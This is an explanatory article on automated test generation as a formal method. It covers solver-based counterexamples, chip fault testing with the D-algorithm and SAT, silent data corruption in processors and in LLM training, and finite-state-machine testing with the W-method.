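# Automated test generation as a formal method for software, hardware and learned AI components

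## Tests, proofs and safety properties

Automated test generation uses computer programs to construct tests for software, electronic circuits and components that learn their behaviour from data. Much of it draws on formal methods, in which engineers describe a system in mathematical logic and then reason about the description. A logical formula can describe exactly those inputs that would make a system misbehave. If the formula has a solution, that solution is a test that exposes the fault, and showing that it has none proves that the fault cannot occur. Engineers applied this idea to computer circuits from around 1960, later to software, and in the past decade to neural networks.

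### A speed limiter

For example, a small program might sit between a vehicle's controls and its motor. It receives a requested speed and a mode number, and the motor gets whatever the program returns.

```
limit(speed, mode):
    cap = 120
    if mode*3 + 7 == 3001:
        cap = MAX
    if speed > cap:
        return cap
    return speed
```

All values are 32-bit integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, and MAX stands for the largest of them, 2,147,483,647. Arithmetic wraps around, as it does on most processors: adding 1 to MAX gives −2³¹. The requirement is that the result never exceeds 120:

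for every speed and every mode, limit(speed, mode) ≤ 120.

A line like this is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do.

A test case for the limiter consists of an input, such as speed 150 and mode 0, and a way of judging whether the resulting behaviour is right, called an oracle. Here limit(150, 0) returns 120 and the test passes. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by where the oracle comes from. In 317 publications, it comes from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 rely on "implicit" oracles, which detect only obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person must check each output.

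A crash detector takes almost no effort to set up as an oracle, but the limiter contains no operation that can crash, so every test of it would pass, including one in which it returned 130. Barr and colleagues call such an oracle unsound because it accepts incorrect behaviour.

The limiter's requirement is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The exact definition comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

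σ ∉ P implies that there is some i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Every run that violates a safety property does so by some identifiable, finite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. One finite run is therefore enough to refute the property. That run, or the input that produces it, is a counterexample and also a failing test case.

A safety property in this sense need not involve danger. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and the standard example is termination. No finite run can refute "the program eventually stops", because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle the part that testing can refute can always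 be separated out. In practice, engineers can also add a deadline. Changing "the brakes eventually engage" to "the brakes engage within 200 milliseconds" gives a safety property that a timed test can refute.

### Why nobody tests every input

Each test checks the limiter's property for only one of the possible pairs of inputs. With two 32-bit inputs there are 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A third 32-bit input would multiply the time by 4.3 billion.

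Faster machines help little with numbers this large. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so all 2⁵⁴ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life, but users still need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly establish a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to reason from its internal structure. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, is therefore more likely to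 be wrong than right.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) states that testers can measure failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ by drawing inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real operation. Passenger aircraft need far lower rates. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose 100 different failures could each bring down an aircraft. For the fleet to suffer none of them, each can occur at a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby cites a calculation by Butler and Finelli that demonstrating such a rate by testing could take 114,000 years.

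### One query, two answers

Reasoning from structure becomes mechanical once the question is a formula. Start from the property and turn it round: is there an input that violates it? For the limiter, the program text translates almost line by line, with c for the cap and r for the result:

- c = MAX if mode·3 + 7 = 3001, and c = 120 otherwise
- r = c if speed > c, and r = speed otherwise
- r > 120

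The last line negates the property. If some speed and mode satisfy all three lines, they form a counterexample, and an engineer can run the limiter on them to reproduce the failure. If no values do, the property is proved for all 2⁶⁴ pairs without running the program.

Programs called SAT and SMT solvers settle such questions. A SAT solver takes a formula over variables that are either true or false and finds values that make the formula true, or shows that none exist. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and other mathematical objects. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2011) describes how most of them work. The SAT part guesses a variable's value, deduces whatever that guess forces, and backs up to try another value when it reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction and has no guesses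 left to revise, the formula is unsatisfiable. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so in the worst case this is no better than exhaustive testing. In practice each contradiction rules out many assignments at once, and by 2011 SAT solvers could check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

A second, specialised solver handles arithmetic. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate this with the conditions that an integer a is not at least 3, and that a is at least 3 or at least 5. The SAT solver treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as true-or-false variables, p₁ and p₂, so the formula becomes "not p₁, and (p₁ or p₂)". It proposes p₁ false and p₂ true. The arithmetic solver rejects this, since no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds the clause "p₁ or not p₂". The SAT solver then finds that no assignment satisfies all the clauses. Without testing individual integers, the two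 solvers have proved that none meets both conditions.

The same code can yield either a proof or a counterexample, depending on how its integers are modelled. Binary search looks up a value in a sorted array by repeatedly reading the position halfway between two markers, low and high, which it computes as (low + high)/2. The safety property is that this position always lies inside the array. With mathematical integers there is no counterexample, because the midpoint of two valid positions lies between them. With 32-bit integers, de Moura and Bjørner give the counterexample low = high = 2³⁰ in an array of length 2³⁰ + 1. The sum should be 2³¹ but wraps around to −2³¹, so the program computes a negative position. Microsoft found several similar overflow bugs in its own code by connecting the SMT solver Z3 to a program-analysis tool.

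A third possibility is that the solver gives no answer in the time available. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LIA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), a contest on integer-arithmetic formulas, the solver Z3-alpha had 20 minutes for each of 300 queries. It found solutions for 111, showed that 123 had none, and ran out of time on 66. A timeout is not evidence of safety. Some methods, which engineers call falsification, are designed only to search for violations, so finding none does not prove that a system is safe.

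The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and the annual Competition on Software Verification penalizes unsound answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest set 36,402 tasks on C programs. A tool earns 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real violation. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancels the points from sixteen correct ones. For many of the tasks, the tool must also supply a "witness", a description of the failing run or an outline of the proof, which a separate program then tries to confirm.

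Sound analysis tools often raise false alarms. They cover every behaviour the program might have, including some that never occur, and report errors in those as well. Jackson (2009), in *Hazards of Verification*, argues that people sifting through a long list of false alarms can overlook a real bug, which makes the analysis unsound in use. His example is the Boeing 747 that flew into the ground in Guam in 1997. He writes that the accident might have been avoided if a low-altitude warning system had not been switched off for giving too many false alarms.

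### What a safety case must establish

Regulators in many industries expect a safety case before a hazardous system goes into service. *What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) quotes a definition that requires developers to use written evidence to make a "convincing and valid argument" that the system is safe enough for its intended use and surroundings. To make this argument, developers must show that the property is the right one, that the mathematical model matches the real system, and that the property holds of the model, but a solver checks only the last of these.

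The limiter's property leaves much unspecified. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy it but leave the vehicle stationary. Negative speeds also satisfy it. For example, limit(−5, 0) returns −5, and whether that is harmless depends on how the motor handles negative numbers. The property also doesn't specify units or account for roads on which 120 is far too fast. Rushby judges that wrong requirements, correctly implemented in software, are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He supports this with aircraft incident and accident reports but gives no count, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement. If he is right, solvers don't address the main source of failure, because they check whether a program satisfies a property, not whether the property is the right one.

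Choosing the property is harder still for a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so researchers can pose the violation query for it as they would for the limiter. Some requirements, such as "the chosen speed never exceeds 120", mean the same thing whether a programmer wrote the controller or training produced it. But "slow down for pedestrians" needs a definition of which camera images contain a pedestrian, and engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because nobody knows how to write that definition.

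A proof can be correct even if its model doesn't match the real system. The binary search proof, for example, is true of mathematical integers but establishes little about a machine with 32-bit integers. Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology* lists other possible mismatches. A proof about C source code relies on the compiler, operating system, libraries and hardware all behaving as the formal account of C prescribes, and the assumptions about the environment may also be wrong.

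Rushby (2005), in *Automated Test Generation And Verified Software*, calls testing a "complementary adjunct" to formal verification. A test runs the real program, so it can expose a compiler bug that no analysis of the source code would reveal, and it can examine the program inside the larger system. Proof also helps testing, because engineers must write down their assumptions to prove anything, and testers can then attack those assumptions one by one. At the most demanding levels of security evaluation, evaluators already direct their attempted break-ins this way.

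Proof also covers cases that testers never think of, often because they share the developer's blind spots. Rushby points to automated analysis that found bugs in avionics code that had already passed testing for the highest level of flight certification. He argues that a violation of even a minor property, such as the absence of division by zero, matters beyond the bug itself because it reveals a situation that everyone had overlooked.

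Rushby describes an analysis by Littlewood and Wright of how much confidence to place in a system that has passed both a proof and a set of tests, where the test oracle comes from the same specification as the proof. If the testers make the tests harder and the system still passes them all, an assessor may rationally become more suspicious of the oracle and no more confident in the system. This does not happen if the proof supports an unconditional claim that the system never fails. That result assumes that the proved property is the whole specification, but many proofs cover much less, such as the absence of runtime errors or the correctness of a single algorithm.

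## Tests generated for faulty chips, from 1959

Even when a chip's design is perfect, manufacturing can break a wire in one chip and leave the next one intact, so manufacturers have to test every chip they make. Software doesn't have this problem, because every copy of a correct program is also correct. Each test takes time on every chip, so manufacturers want a small set of tests that still catches most defects. Choosing such a set by hand became impractical as circuits grew, and chip makers automated test generation well before software companies did.

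### Wires stuck at 0 or 1

Trying every input is as impractical for a chip as for the speed limiter, so engineers start from a fault model, a list of the faults that the tests should detect. The most widely used is the stuck-at model, which the engineering website Accendo Reliability traces to a 1959 paper by R. D. Eldred. It assumes that a defect holds one wire permanently at 0 or 1 and that the rest of the circuit works. Provan and Domich (1983) explain in *On Generalizing the D-Algorithm* that breaks and shorts in a wire can have this effect.

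Each wire has only two such faults, so the list grows in proportion to the number of wires. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, has three wires and therefore six faults, and three of its four input patterns are enough to detect them all. In *Techniques for the diagnosis of switching circuit failures*, Galey, Norby and Roth (1961) described a program that found such patterns for circuits with up to 35 inputs. It worked out every input pattern that would reveal each failure, then picked a small set that together revealed them all. For a circuit with 8 inputs and 102 possible failures, an IBM 7090 computer took 2.12 minutes to find four patterns, out of a possible 256, that were enough.

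### The D-algorithm

In 1966 Roth, of IBM, published a method that constructs a test for one chosen fault. It tracks the good chip and the faulty chip together, giving each wire one of five values. The values 0 and 1 mean both chips carry that value, and X means the value is not yet decided. D means 1 in the good chip and 0 in the faulty one, and D̄ means the reverse. A test is an input that puts D or D̄ on an output, where the difference between the two chips is visible.

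Suppose that in the circuit z = (a AND b) OR c, the wire d between the two gates is stuck at 0.

1. **Activate the fault.** The good chip must carry the opposite value, so d has to be 1 there. In the faulty chip it is 0, which makes d equal to D.
2. **Propagate the effect.** The OR gate passes D on only if its other input is 0. If c were 1, then z would be 1 in both chips. So c = 0, and z becomes D.
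3. **Justify the values.** The AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so a = 1 and b = 1.

The test is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. A good chip outputs 1 and a faulty chip outputs 0.

Every step here was forced, but larger circuits offer choices. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, for instance, and a wire may lead to the output by several routes. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the algorithm backtracks, which means that it returns to the latest choice with an untried alternative. This circuit, adapted from the university lecture slides UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing*, shows how that happens:

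```
h   = a AND b
j   = NOT (b AND c)
k   = h OR j
out = k AND e
```

Suppose b is stuck at 0. Activation sets b to 1, so b carries D, and the fault's effect can travel through h or j. The algorithm first tries h, with a = 1. For k to pass the effect on, j must be 0 in both chips, but that requires b to be 1 in both, and b is 0 in the faulty chip. Using both routes at once also fails. With c = 1, h carries D and j carries D̄, so one of them is 1 in each chip and k is 1 in both. The algorithm backtracks and sets a = 0 to block the route through h. The effect then travels through j alone and reaches the output with e = 1. The test is a = 0, b = 1, c = 1, e = 1.

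Before 1966, engineers were already tracing single routes from a fault to an output. Provan and Domich point out that this approach lacked a systematic search and missed faults that show up only when their effect travels along several routes at once. Roth's method dealt with both problems. It either finds a test or, after exhausting the alternatives, shows that none exists.

### When no test exists

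Changing one input of the first circuit gives z = (a AND b) OR a. The fault is again d, the AND gate's output, stuck at 0. Activating the fault requires a = 1 and b = 1. Propagating it requires the OR gate's other input to be 0, but that input is also a, which must be 1. The fault has no other activating inputs and no other route to the output, so the search ends without a test.

That failure proves that a chip with d stuck at 0 behaves exactly like a good one on every input. Engineers call such a fault redundant. A designer can replace d with a constant 0. The OR gate then just passes a through, so both gates are unnecessary. Checking the four possible inputs confirms that z always equals a.

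Designers can also use a test generator to prove that two versions of a circuit are equivalent. They give both versions the same inputs and connect the outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. Then they have the generator search for a test that detects the XOR gate's output stuck at 0. Such a test has to make the output 1, so it is an input on which the versions disagree. If the generator proves that no such test exists, the versions agree on every input.

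Veneris, Chang and colleagues, in *Fault Equivalence and Diagnostic Test Generation Using ATPG*, applied a similar idea to pairs of faults, to help engineers diagnose failed chips. They built a circuit with a switch that selects one fault or the other, then searched for a test of the switch. If none exists, no input can tell the two faults apart. They compared this method with simulation, which grouped faults that responded identically to 1,000 random inputs. In one benchmark circuit, simulation found 1,184 groups, 18% fewer than the actual 1,443.

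Some faults are untestable because engineers duplicated logic on purpose, so that a single fault would do no harm. If a fault never affects the outputs, no test at the outputs can detect it. A chip can therefore leave the factory with its backup already broken unless the designers provide a way to test each copy separately.

### PODEM, FAN and faster searches

The D-algorithm assigns values to wires inside the circuit and may take a long time to find that no input can produce them. PODEM, which Goel introduced in 1981, chooses values only for the circuit's inputs and calculates the rest from them. In the redundant circuit above, it needs to try only the two values of a, without choosing a value for b. If a is 0, the fault isn't activated, and if a is 1, the OR gate hides it.

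*On the Acceleration of Test Generation Algorithms* (Fujiwara and Shimono, 1983) introduced FAN, an algorithm that was faster than PODEM. FAN finds the gates that every route from the fault to an output must pass through, and immediately sets their other inputs to values that let the fault's effect through. In parts of the circuit where no wire branches, any required value can be justified without a search, so FAN stops at the edge of such a part and fills in its inputs at the end.

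SOCRATES, from 1988, also stores indirect consequences. For example, suppose f = (a OR b) AND (b OR c). If b is 1, then f must be 1, so if f is 0, b must be 0. Checking one gate at a time doesn't reveal the second fact, because three different input combinations make the final AND gate output 0. SOCRATES uses the stored fact to rule out choices that can't work earlier in the search.

UMBC lists estimated speedups over the D-algorithm of 7 for PODEM, 23 for FAN, 1,574 for SOCRATES and 25,057 for a program published by Tafertshofer and colleagues in 1997. The comparisons are rough because some figures, including the one for SOCRATES, are for complete test-generation systems and others are for a search algorithm alone. Random inputs typically detect 60–80% of faults with little computation, so engineers can save the more computationally intensive search for the rest.

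All of these programs can be very slow in the worst case. Ibarra and Sahni showed in 1975 that test generation is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all of them in a reasonable time. *Efficient Generation of Test Patterns Using Boolean Satisfiability* (Larrabee, 1990) gives a short argument for why the problem is so hard. Any logical formula made of clauses, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", can be turned into a circuit with one OR gate per clause, all feeding into an AND gate. A test for the AND gate's output stuck at 0 must make that output 1 in a working circuit, so it is exactly a solution of the formula. A test generator that was always fast would therefore also be a fast SAT solver.

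The difficulty comes from wires whose branches later meet again, as those of wire *a* do in the redundant circuit. In a circuit without such wires, a program could generate each test in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

### Chip tests as SAT problems

Larrabee also went in the other direction and turned test generation into SAT. Her program writes a formula for the good circuit, another for the faulty circuit, and a condition that their outputs differ. For the first example, with d′ and z′ as the faulty chip's wires, this gives:

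- d = a AND b
- z = d OR c
- d′ = 0
- z′ = d′ OR c
- z ≠ z′

The third and fourth lines give z′ = c. If c is 1, both outputs are 1, which breaks the last line. So c is 0 and z must be 1, which forces d, a and b to be 1. This is the same test as before. Replacing c with a in the second and fourth lines gives the redundant circuit, and the formula then has no solution.

Each gate becomes a few clauses. For example, d = a AND b becomes "not d, or a", "not d, or b" and "d, or not a, or not b". Larrabee found that in practice 80–90% of the clauses had only two parts. That helps because a program can solve a formula made entirely of two-part clauses in time proportional to its length. Her solver runs through solutions of the two-part clauses and uses the longer ones to rule out candidates early.

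On ten standard benchmark circuits, the program either found a test for every fault or proved the fault redundant, which only one other published system had done. The slowest circuit took 639 seconds. Between 0% and 4.92% of the faults in each circuit were redundant. When Larrabee removed the indirect consequences borrowed from SOCRATES, the program failed to resolve 0.44% of the faults in one circuit, and allowing it to run 1,000 times as long didn't help.

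As chips grew, the older programs that search the circuit directly left more and more faults without a test. *Robust Algorithms for High Quality Test Pattern Generation Using Boolean Satisfiability*, by Eggersglüß and Drechsler, describes the renewed interest in fast and reliable generators that followed. If a program stops searching without an answer, the manufacturer doesn't know whether the fault is harmless or a defect that the tests will miss.

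### Circuits with memory

In the circuits so far, the output depended only on the current input, but most chips also store values from one clock cycle to the next. Suppose a fault has an effect only when a 32-bit counter reaches its maximum. If the counter starts at zero, a tester would have to run the chip for more than four billion cycles to activate the fault.

Scan chains avoid the wait by adding a test mode that links the chip's memory elements into one long chain. The tester shifts any desired values into the chain, one bit at a time, runs the chip normally for one cycle, and shifts the results out. During that cycle, the chip acts as a circuit without memory whose inputs include the stored values, so the methods above apply unchanged. According to UMBC, the extra hardware takes up 5–20% of the silicon area. Scan also needs extra pins, affects the chip's performance and makes each test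 slower to apply.

A scan test can put the chip into a state that it would never reach in normal use. This helps find defects, but some chips may fail the test because of a fault that would never have affected a user.

### What full fault coverage leaves out

Fault coverage is the share of the modelled faults that a set of tests detects. According to UMBC, tests that designers write themselves detect 70–75% of stuck-at faults, and automatic generation raises coverage above 98%. If a set detects every fault that the generator hasn't proved redundant, passing it guarantees that an individual chip has no single stuck-at fault that could change its outputs. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of fault.

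The circuit z = (a AND b) OR c has five wires and ten possible stuck-at faults. With inputs written in the order a, b, c, the tests 110, 010, 100 and 001 detect all ten. Suppose a defect makes the AND gate output 1 when both its inputs are 0, but the gate otherwise works. The first three tests never set both inputs to 0. The fourth does, but because c = 1, the circuit outputs 1 with or without the defect. The chip therefore passes all four tests but outputs 1 instead of 0 on 000.

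Engineers can add such defects to the fault model. Provan and Domich extended the D-algorithm to handle wires shorted together and circuits with several faults at once. They left out intermittent faults because their method requires a fault to have a consistent effect. Even with such extensions, the guarantee covers only the faults in the model.

The guarantee does not cover design errors. The generator calculates the expected outputs from the design, so the design serves as the oracle, and a chip that accurately reproduces a wrong design passes. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor was a design error of this kind.

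### Processors that miscompute in service

Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google had found processor cores in its large data centres making errors that manufacturing tests had missed. These "mercurial" cores often produce wrong results without a crash or warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google didn't publish exact rates, but *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes its paper at length, gives "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines".

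The same post recounts a case from Facebook in which files went missing from a database. Engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one processor. When a program on that core computed 1.1⁵³ and rounded down, it got 0 instead of 156, although 1.1⁵² correctly gave 142. The software treated the 0 as a file size and skipped the file. To isolate the error, the engineers had to cut the code that reproduced it from 430,000 lines to 60.

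One of Google's examples shows how such a core can pass a sensible oracle. The core encrypted data wrongly, but its decryption contained a matching error, so encrypting a message and decrypting it on the same core returned the original. Decrypting the message on any other core produced gibberish.

Cloud companies usually don't have a chip's circuit design, so they can't run the chip maker's test generator themselves. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google generated tests without the design. Google fuzzed a software imitation of the processor, which means it ran the imitation on very many generated inputs. It kept each input that exercised a new part of the imitation's code, because that input might also exercise an unusual part of the real chip. Each test is a program, typically under 100 bytes, stored with its starting state and the correct final state.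 To find that final state, Google ran the test on every type of processor in its fleet and kept the test only if they all produced the same result.

That check makes the oracle good at finding individual damaged chips but poor at finding design errors. If every chip of one type shares a bug, that type's results differ from those of the other types, and Google discards the test. If all types share the bug, the wrong answer becomes the expected one.

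Google ran about 500,000 of these tests on machines in normal use, taking four cores at a time for up to two minutes. About 45% of the defects found had escaped all of Google's other tools. Some machines failed almost immediately, but others needed days of testing before they made one error. Chips also wear out, so Google has to keep testing each core throughout its life. Unlike a stuck-at test set, SiliFuzz has no list of faults to cover, so no number of passed tests can show that a core is sound.

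### Errors while training AI models

Training a large language model is especially vulnerable to silent errors because thousands of processors work on the same calculation for weeks. At each step, they compute and combine gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's parameters. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) relays ByteDance's warning that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine. In 2023, Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

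In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the training of two small language models to see which errors do lasting damage. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers from one part of the model and flipped four random bits in each. Most errors in the forward calculation, which produces the model's predictions, caused a jump in the model's error rate that later faded. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word, barely showed at first but did the most lasting damage. Watching for sudden jumps in the error rate would therefore miss some of the most harmful faults.

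The remedy is to compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results, while checks that need less computation cover the rest of the forward calculation. Gradients are protected by scaling them up beforehand. Flipping a particular bit from 0 to 1 can multiply a small number by 2³², whereas flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount, which is harmless. Scaling makes the harmless flip more likely. On two other models, both tiny by current standards at 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters, the protection added 1.65–6.76% to the running time and kept training close to normal.

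Computing a result twice exposes an error only if the error doesn't repeat. Xia and colleagues assume brief, one-off faults, but core 59 gave the same wrong answer every time, so a second calculation on it would have agreed with the first. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines permanent faults in AI processors and lists hidden manufacturing defects and ageing among the causes. To catch such faults, an operator would have to repeat the work on a different processor or test the hardware separately.

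It also matters whether random bit flips resemble the errors that damaged chips produce. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that many software experiments rely on such hypothetical error patterns. To get more realistic ones, the researchers used three million simulator-hours to inject faults into individual logic gates in a model of a data-centre processor and record how the results changed.

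## What a finite set of tests can prove, 1970–1995

Testing a NAND gate on all four of its input patterns can prove that it responds correctly to each one. The multiplier that Dijkstra described had far too many possible inputs to test them all, and he concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...".

Over the next 25 years, other researchers worked out conditions under which a finite set of tests does show that a program has no bugs. All of them require the tester to know something about the program beforehand, and it is often hard to see how anyone could know it.

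### Reliable and valid criteria

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart published an early result of this kind in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They studied selection criteria, which are rules such as "execute every line at least once" that many different test sets can satisfy. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their two conditions as logical formulas, which amount to this:

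- A criterion is **reliable** if the test sets that satisfy it all give the same verdict. Either every one of them passes or every one fails.
- A criterion is **valid** if, whenever the program mishandles some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a test criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program passed such a set but mishandled some input, validity would mean that another set satisfying the criterion fails. Reliability would then mean that the first set fails too, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

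The speed limiter shows how easily a sensible criterion falls short. Its cap rises to MAX in only one mode, 998, because 998·3 + 7 = 3001. In that mode, any speed above 120 exposes the fault. One criterion is to follow every path through the program that some input can follow. The inputs (100, 0), (150, 0) and (100, 998) cover all three such paths, and all three tests pass. Replacing the last input with (150, 998) covers the same paths, but now a test fails. The criterion is therefore valid but not reliable. The criterion "test only in mode 0" is reliable but not valid, because every test set that satisfies it passes despite the fault. Goodenough and Gerhart gave their own examples to show that covering all statements, conditions or paths is usually not enough.

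Proving that a criterion meets both conditions is about as hard as proving the program correct. In the extreme case, a criterion selects only the empty test set. That set always passes, so the criterion is reliable, but it is valid only if the program has no faults. Running a larger test set checks some of the inputs, but someone still has to prove that any fault would make every selected set fail, which requires reasoning about all the inputs. Bougé calls this proof the "transcendental part" of testing, as opposed to running the tests. Both conditions also concern one particular program, so fixing a bug can mean redoing the proof.

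Bougé's remedy was to state assumptions about the family of programs to which the tested one belongs. For example, suppose a tester knows that a program computes a·x + b but doesn't know the constants a and b. Two tests with different values of x determine both constants, and therefore the program's output for every other x. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves more generally that if a program and its correct counterpart both belong to a known finite family, finitely many tests can establish that the two are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the family's size, so even a very large family needs few tests. Stuck-at test sets for chips rely on the same kind of assumption, because they are complete only for the listed faults.

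### The W-method

Many control programs can be modelled as finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, and its response and next state depend only on its current state and the input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example:

| State | Coin (c) | Push (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | no response; becomes unlocked | "locked"; stays locked |
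| Unlocked | no response; stays unlocked | "free"; becomes locked |

No finite test set can prove that an arbitrary machine matches this table. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine could behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, ruled this out by assuming that the machine has at most m states. The Soviet researcher M. P. Vasilevskii had published a similar method in 1973.

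The method, now called the W-method, needs two sets of input sequences. The first, P, reaches every state and then takes every transition out of it. For the turnstile, P consists of the empty sequence, c, p, cc and cp. The second, W, tells the states apart. Here W contains only p, because a push produces "locked" in one state and "free" in the other. If the table has n states, each test joins three pieces:

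a sequence from P, then any m − n or fewer inputs, then a sequence from W.

With m = n = 2, the middle piece is empty and the tests are p, cp, pp, ccp and cpp. Because pp begins with p and cpp begins with cp, it is enough to run pp, ccp and cpp, each from the locked state. Any two-state machine that responds correctly to these three tests responds correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes.

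Covering every transition is much weaker. The single test pccp takes each of the four transitions once. Suppose a faulty turnstile stays unlocked after someone walks through, which Chow calls a transfer error. It responds to pccp exactly as a correct one does, because the test ends before the wrong state affects any output. The test cpp catches the fault, since the second push produces "free" instead of "locked".

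Chow's proof explains the middle piece. If the unknown machine passes the tests, W must divide its states into at least n groups that respond differently. States in the same group may still differ, but only after further inputs. Each additional input before W adds at least one group until every state has its own, so m − n additional inputs are enough for m states. The tests then match each state and transition of the unknown machine to one in the table.

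These additional inputs also make the test suite grow exponentially with m. For the turnstile, the suite contains 3 × 2ᵐ⁻² tests after redundant ones are removed, which is 6 tests for m = 3, 3,072 for m = 12 and more than three billion for m = 32. For a machine with 20 kinds of input, each additional state would multiply the number of tests by roughly 20. If the tester underestimates m, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a turnstile that opens without payment on the fifth push in a row has six states but passes all three tests in the suite for m = 2. The suite for m = 6 has 48 tests, including one with six pushes in a row that exposes the fault.

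Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, generating tests from each design and checking the responses against its specification. He assumed each time that the correct version had no more states than the design. A graphics command language with seven states needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors, but covering every transition would also have found them. In a five-state process-control module, 48 tests revealed a subtle error that transition coverage could have missed. A telephone-switching design needed 135 tests, which Chow's team never finished checking. The theorem doesn't depend on these results, but one error in one small module is little evidence that the method is useful in practice.

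The bound on m remains the weak point. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional true-or-false variable in a program can double its number of states, so a tester who can't see inside has no good way to justify a small m. They proved that the W-method's guarantee covers many more machines than Chow's theorem established. If k is the number of additional inputs in the middle piece, their proof instead assumes that every state of the unknown machine lies within k inputs of a state that the tester reaches by one of the shortest routes in the table. For the turnstile with k = 10, the same 3,072 tests cover machines with as many as 3,071 states, compared with 12 before. The tests still miss faults that need a long, specific sequence of inputs, such as a free passage on the thousandth push.

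*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that, for some classes of system and some definitions of correct behaviour, the W-method and two methods derived from it produce incomplete test suites unless the set W distinguishes the states in a stricter sense.

The W-method is now used mainly in automata learning, where a program works out a state machine for a system it can't see inside. The learner guesses a machine, compares it with the real system using a W-method suite, and uses any failed test to improve the guess. Once every test passes, the guess is right, provided the system has no more states than the assumed bound. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders et al., 2026) names two libraries, LearnLib and AALpy, that include the W-method for this purpose. It also extends the method to nondeterministic machines, which can move to different states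 on the same input. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) studies smaller suites that are complete under additional conditions.

### Writing down the assumptions

Marie-Claude Gaudel's survey *Testing can be formal, too* (1995) starts from the set of all tests that a specification implies and asks what would justify leaving most of them out. Her specifications consist of equations, some with conditions attached. Two would describe the limiter completely:

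- if speed ≤ 120, then limit(speed, mode) = speed
- if speed > 120, then limit(speed, mode) = 120

The exhaustive test set contains every version of these lines with the variables replaced by numbers, giving one test for each of the 2⁶⁴ input pairs. Even passing all of these tests proves the program correct only under some minimal assumptions. One is that the program behaves like a mathematical function, with no hidden memory that could change its answer when the same input is repeated.

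Testers can shrink this set with a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that if the program handles one input in a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. With one group for speeds up to 120 and another for higher speeds, two tests are enough, such as (100, 0) and (150, 0). The limiter passes both despite being wrong, because the hypothesis is false for the second group. Gaudel's theory can't prevent this, but it requires testers to present their hypotheses with the test set. An engineer who has to write "the mode makes no difference" has a reason to check the code for modes.

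A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that a program that handles every input up to a certain size also handles larger ones, however large they grow. For example, a tester might try a sorting program on all lists of up to four items from a small alphabet. A program that reserves space for 256 items and fails on the 257th violates the hypothesis. Gaudel reports that Marc Phalippou, in a thesis at France Télécom's research laboratory, found that most methods for testing state machines rely on a version of this hypothesis.

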